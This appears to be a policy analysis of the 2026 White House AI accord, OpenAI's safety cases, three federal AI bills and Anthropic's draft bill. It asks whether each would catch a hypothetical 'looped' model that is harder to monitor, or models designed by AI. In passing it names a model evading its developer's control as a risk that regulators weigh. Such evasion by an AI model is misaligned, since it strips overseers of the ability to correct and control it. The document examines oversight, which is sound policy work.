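Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company promised internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent auditor and oversight by a board committee. The controls include monitoring models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.

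The accord's four commitments don't mention architecture or AI's part in designing models. An auditor could still ask how the developer planned to monitor a looped model. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common auditor or testing method, so one auditor might treat the doubled depth as a serious problem while another never asks about it. The government has told the companies to hire their auditors by 31 December.

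OpenAI also now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a leading model much more capable, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A looped design takes effect earlier, in pretraining, so a safety case written just before reinforcement learning could come after most of the money had been spent. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman went further at the United Nations in September. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports him saying that developers should not train AI systems unless they can make a strong case that people will stay in control of them.

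Congress has not passed a law on leading AI models, but California, New York and Illinois have their own. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main requirement | How it might affect the looped design |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate models, without binding federal safety standards | Evaluators could report that the model is harder to monitor |
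| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | The regulator could refuse to approve the trained model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies and test models before internal use | Evaluators could object before the developer's own staff use the model |

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of these bills sets rules for architectures or requires developers to disclose that an AI designed a model. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing AI authorship, because it would let the regulator require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim thinks this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. These powers might also let it require a named person who can explain each major change, or set a limit like Pachocki's.

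Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that sets a much higher bar for government action. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The government could not block a model only because its design made it harder to monitor, since the regulator would have to show that a particular disaster was close.

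Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it this month, they would not apply until mid-2028. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring about as much progress as three years at the earlier pace. The imaginary developer could train its looped model, use it to design a successor and replace that successor too before having to show a regulator anything about the original change.
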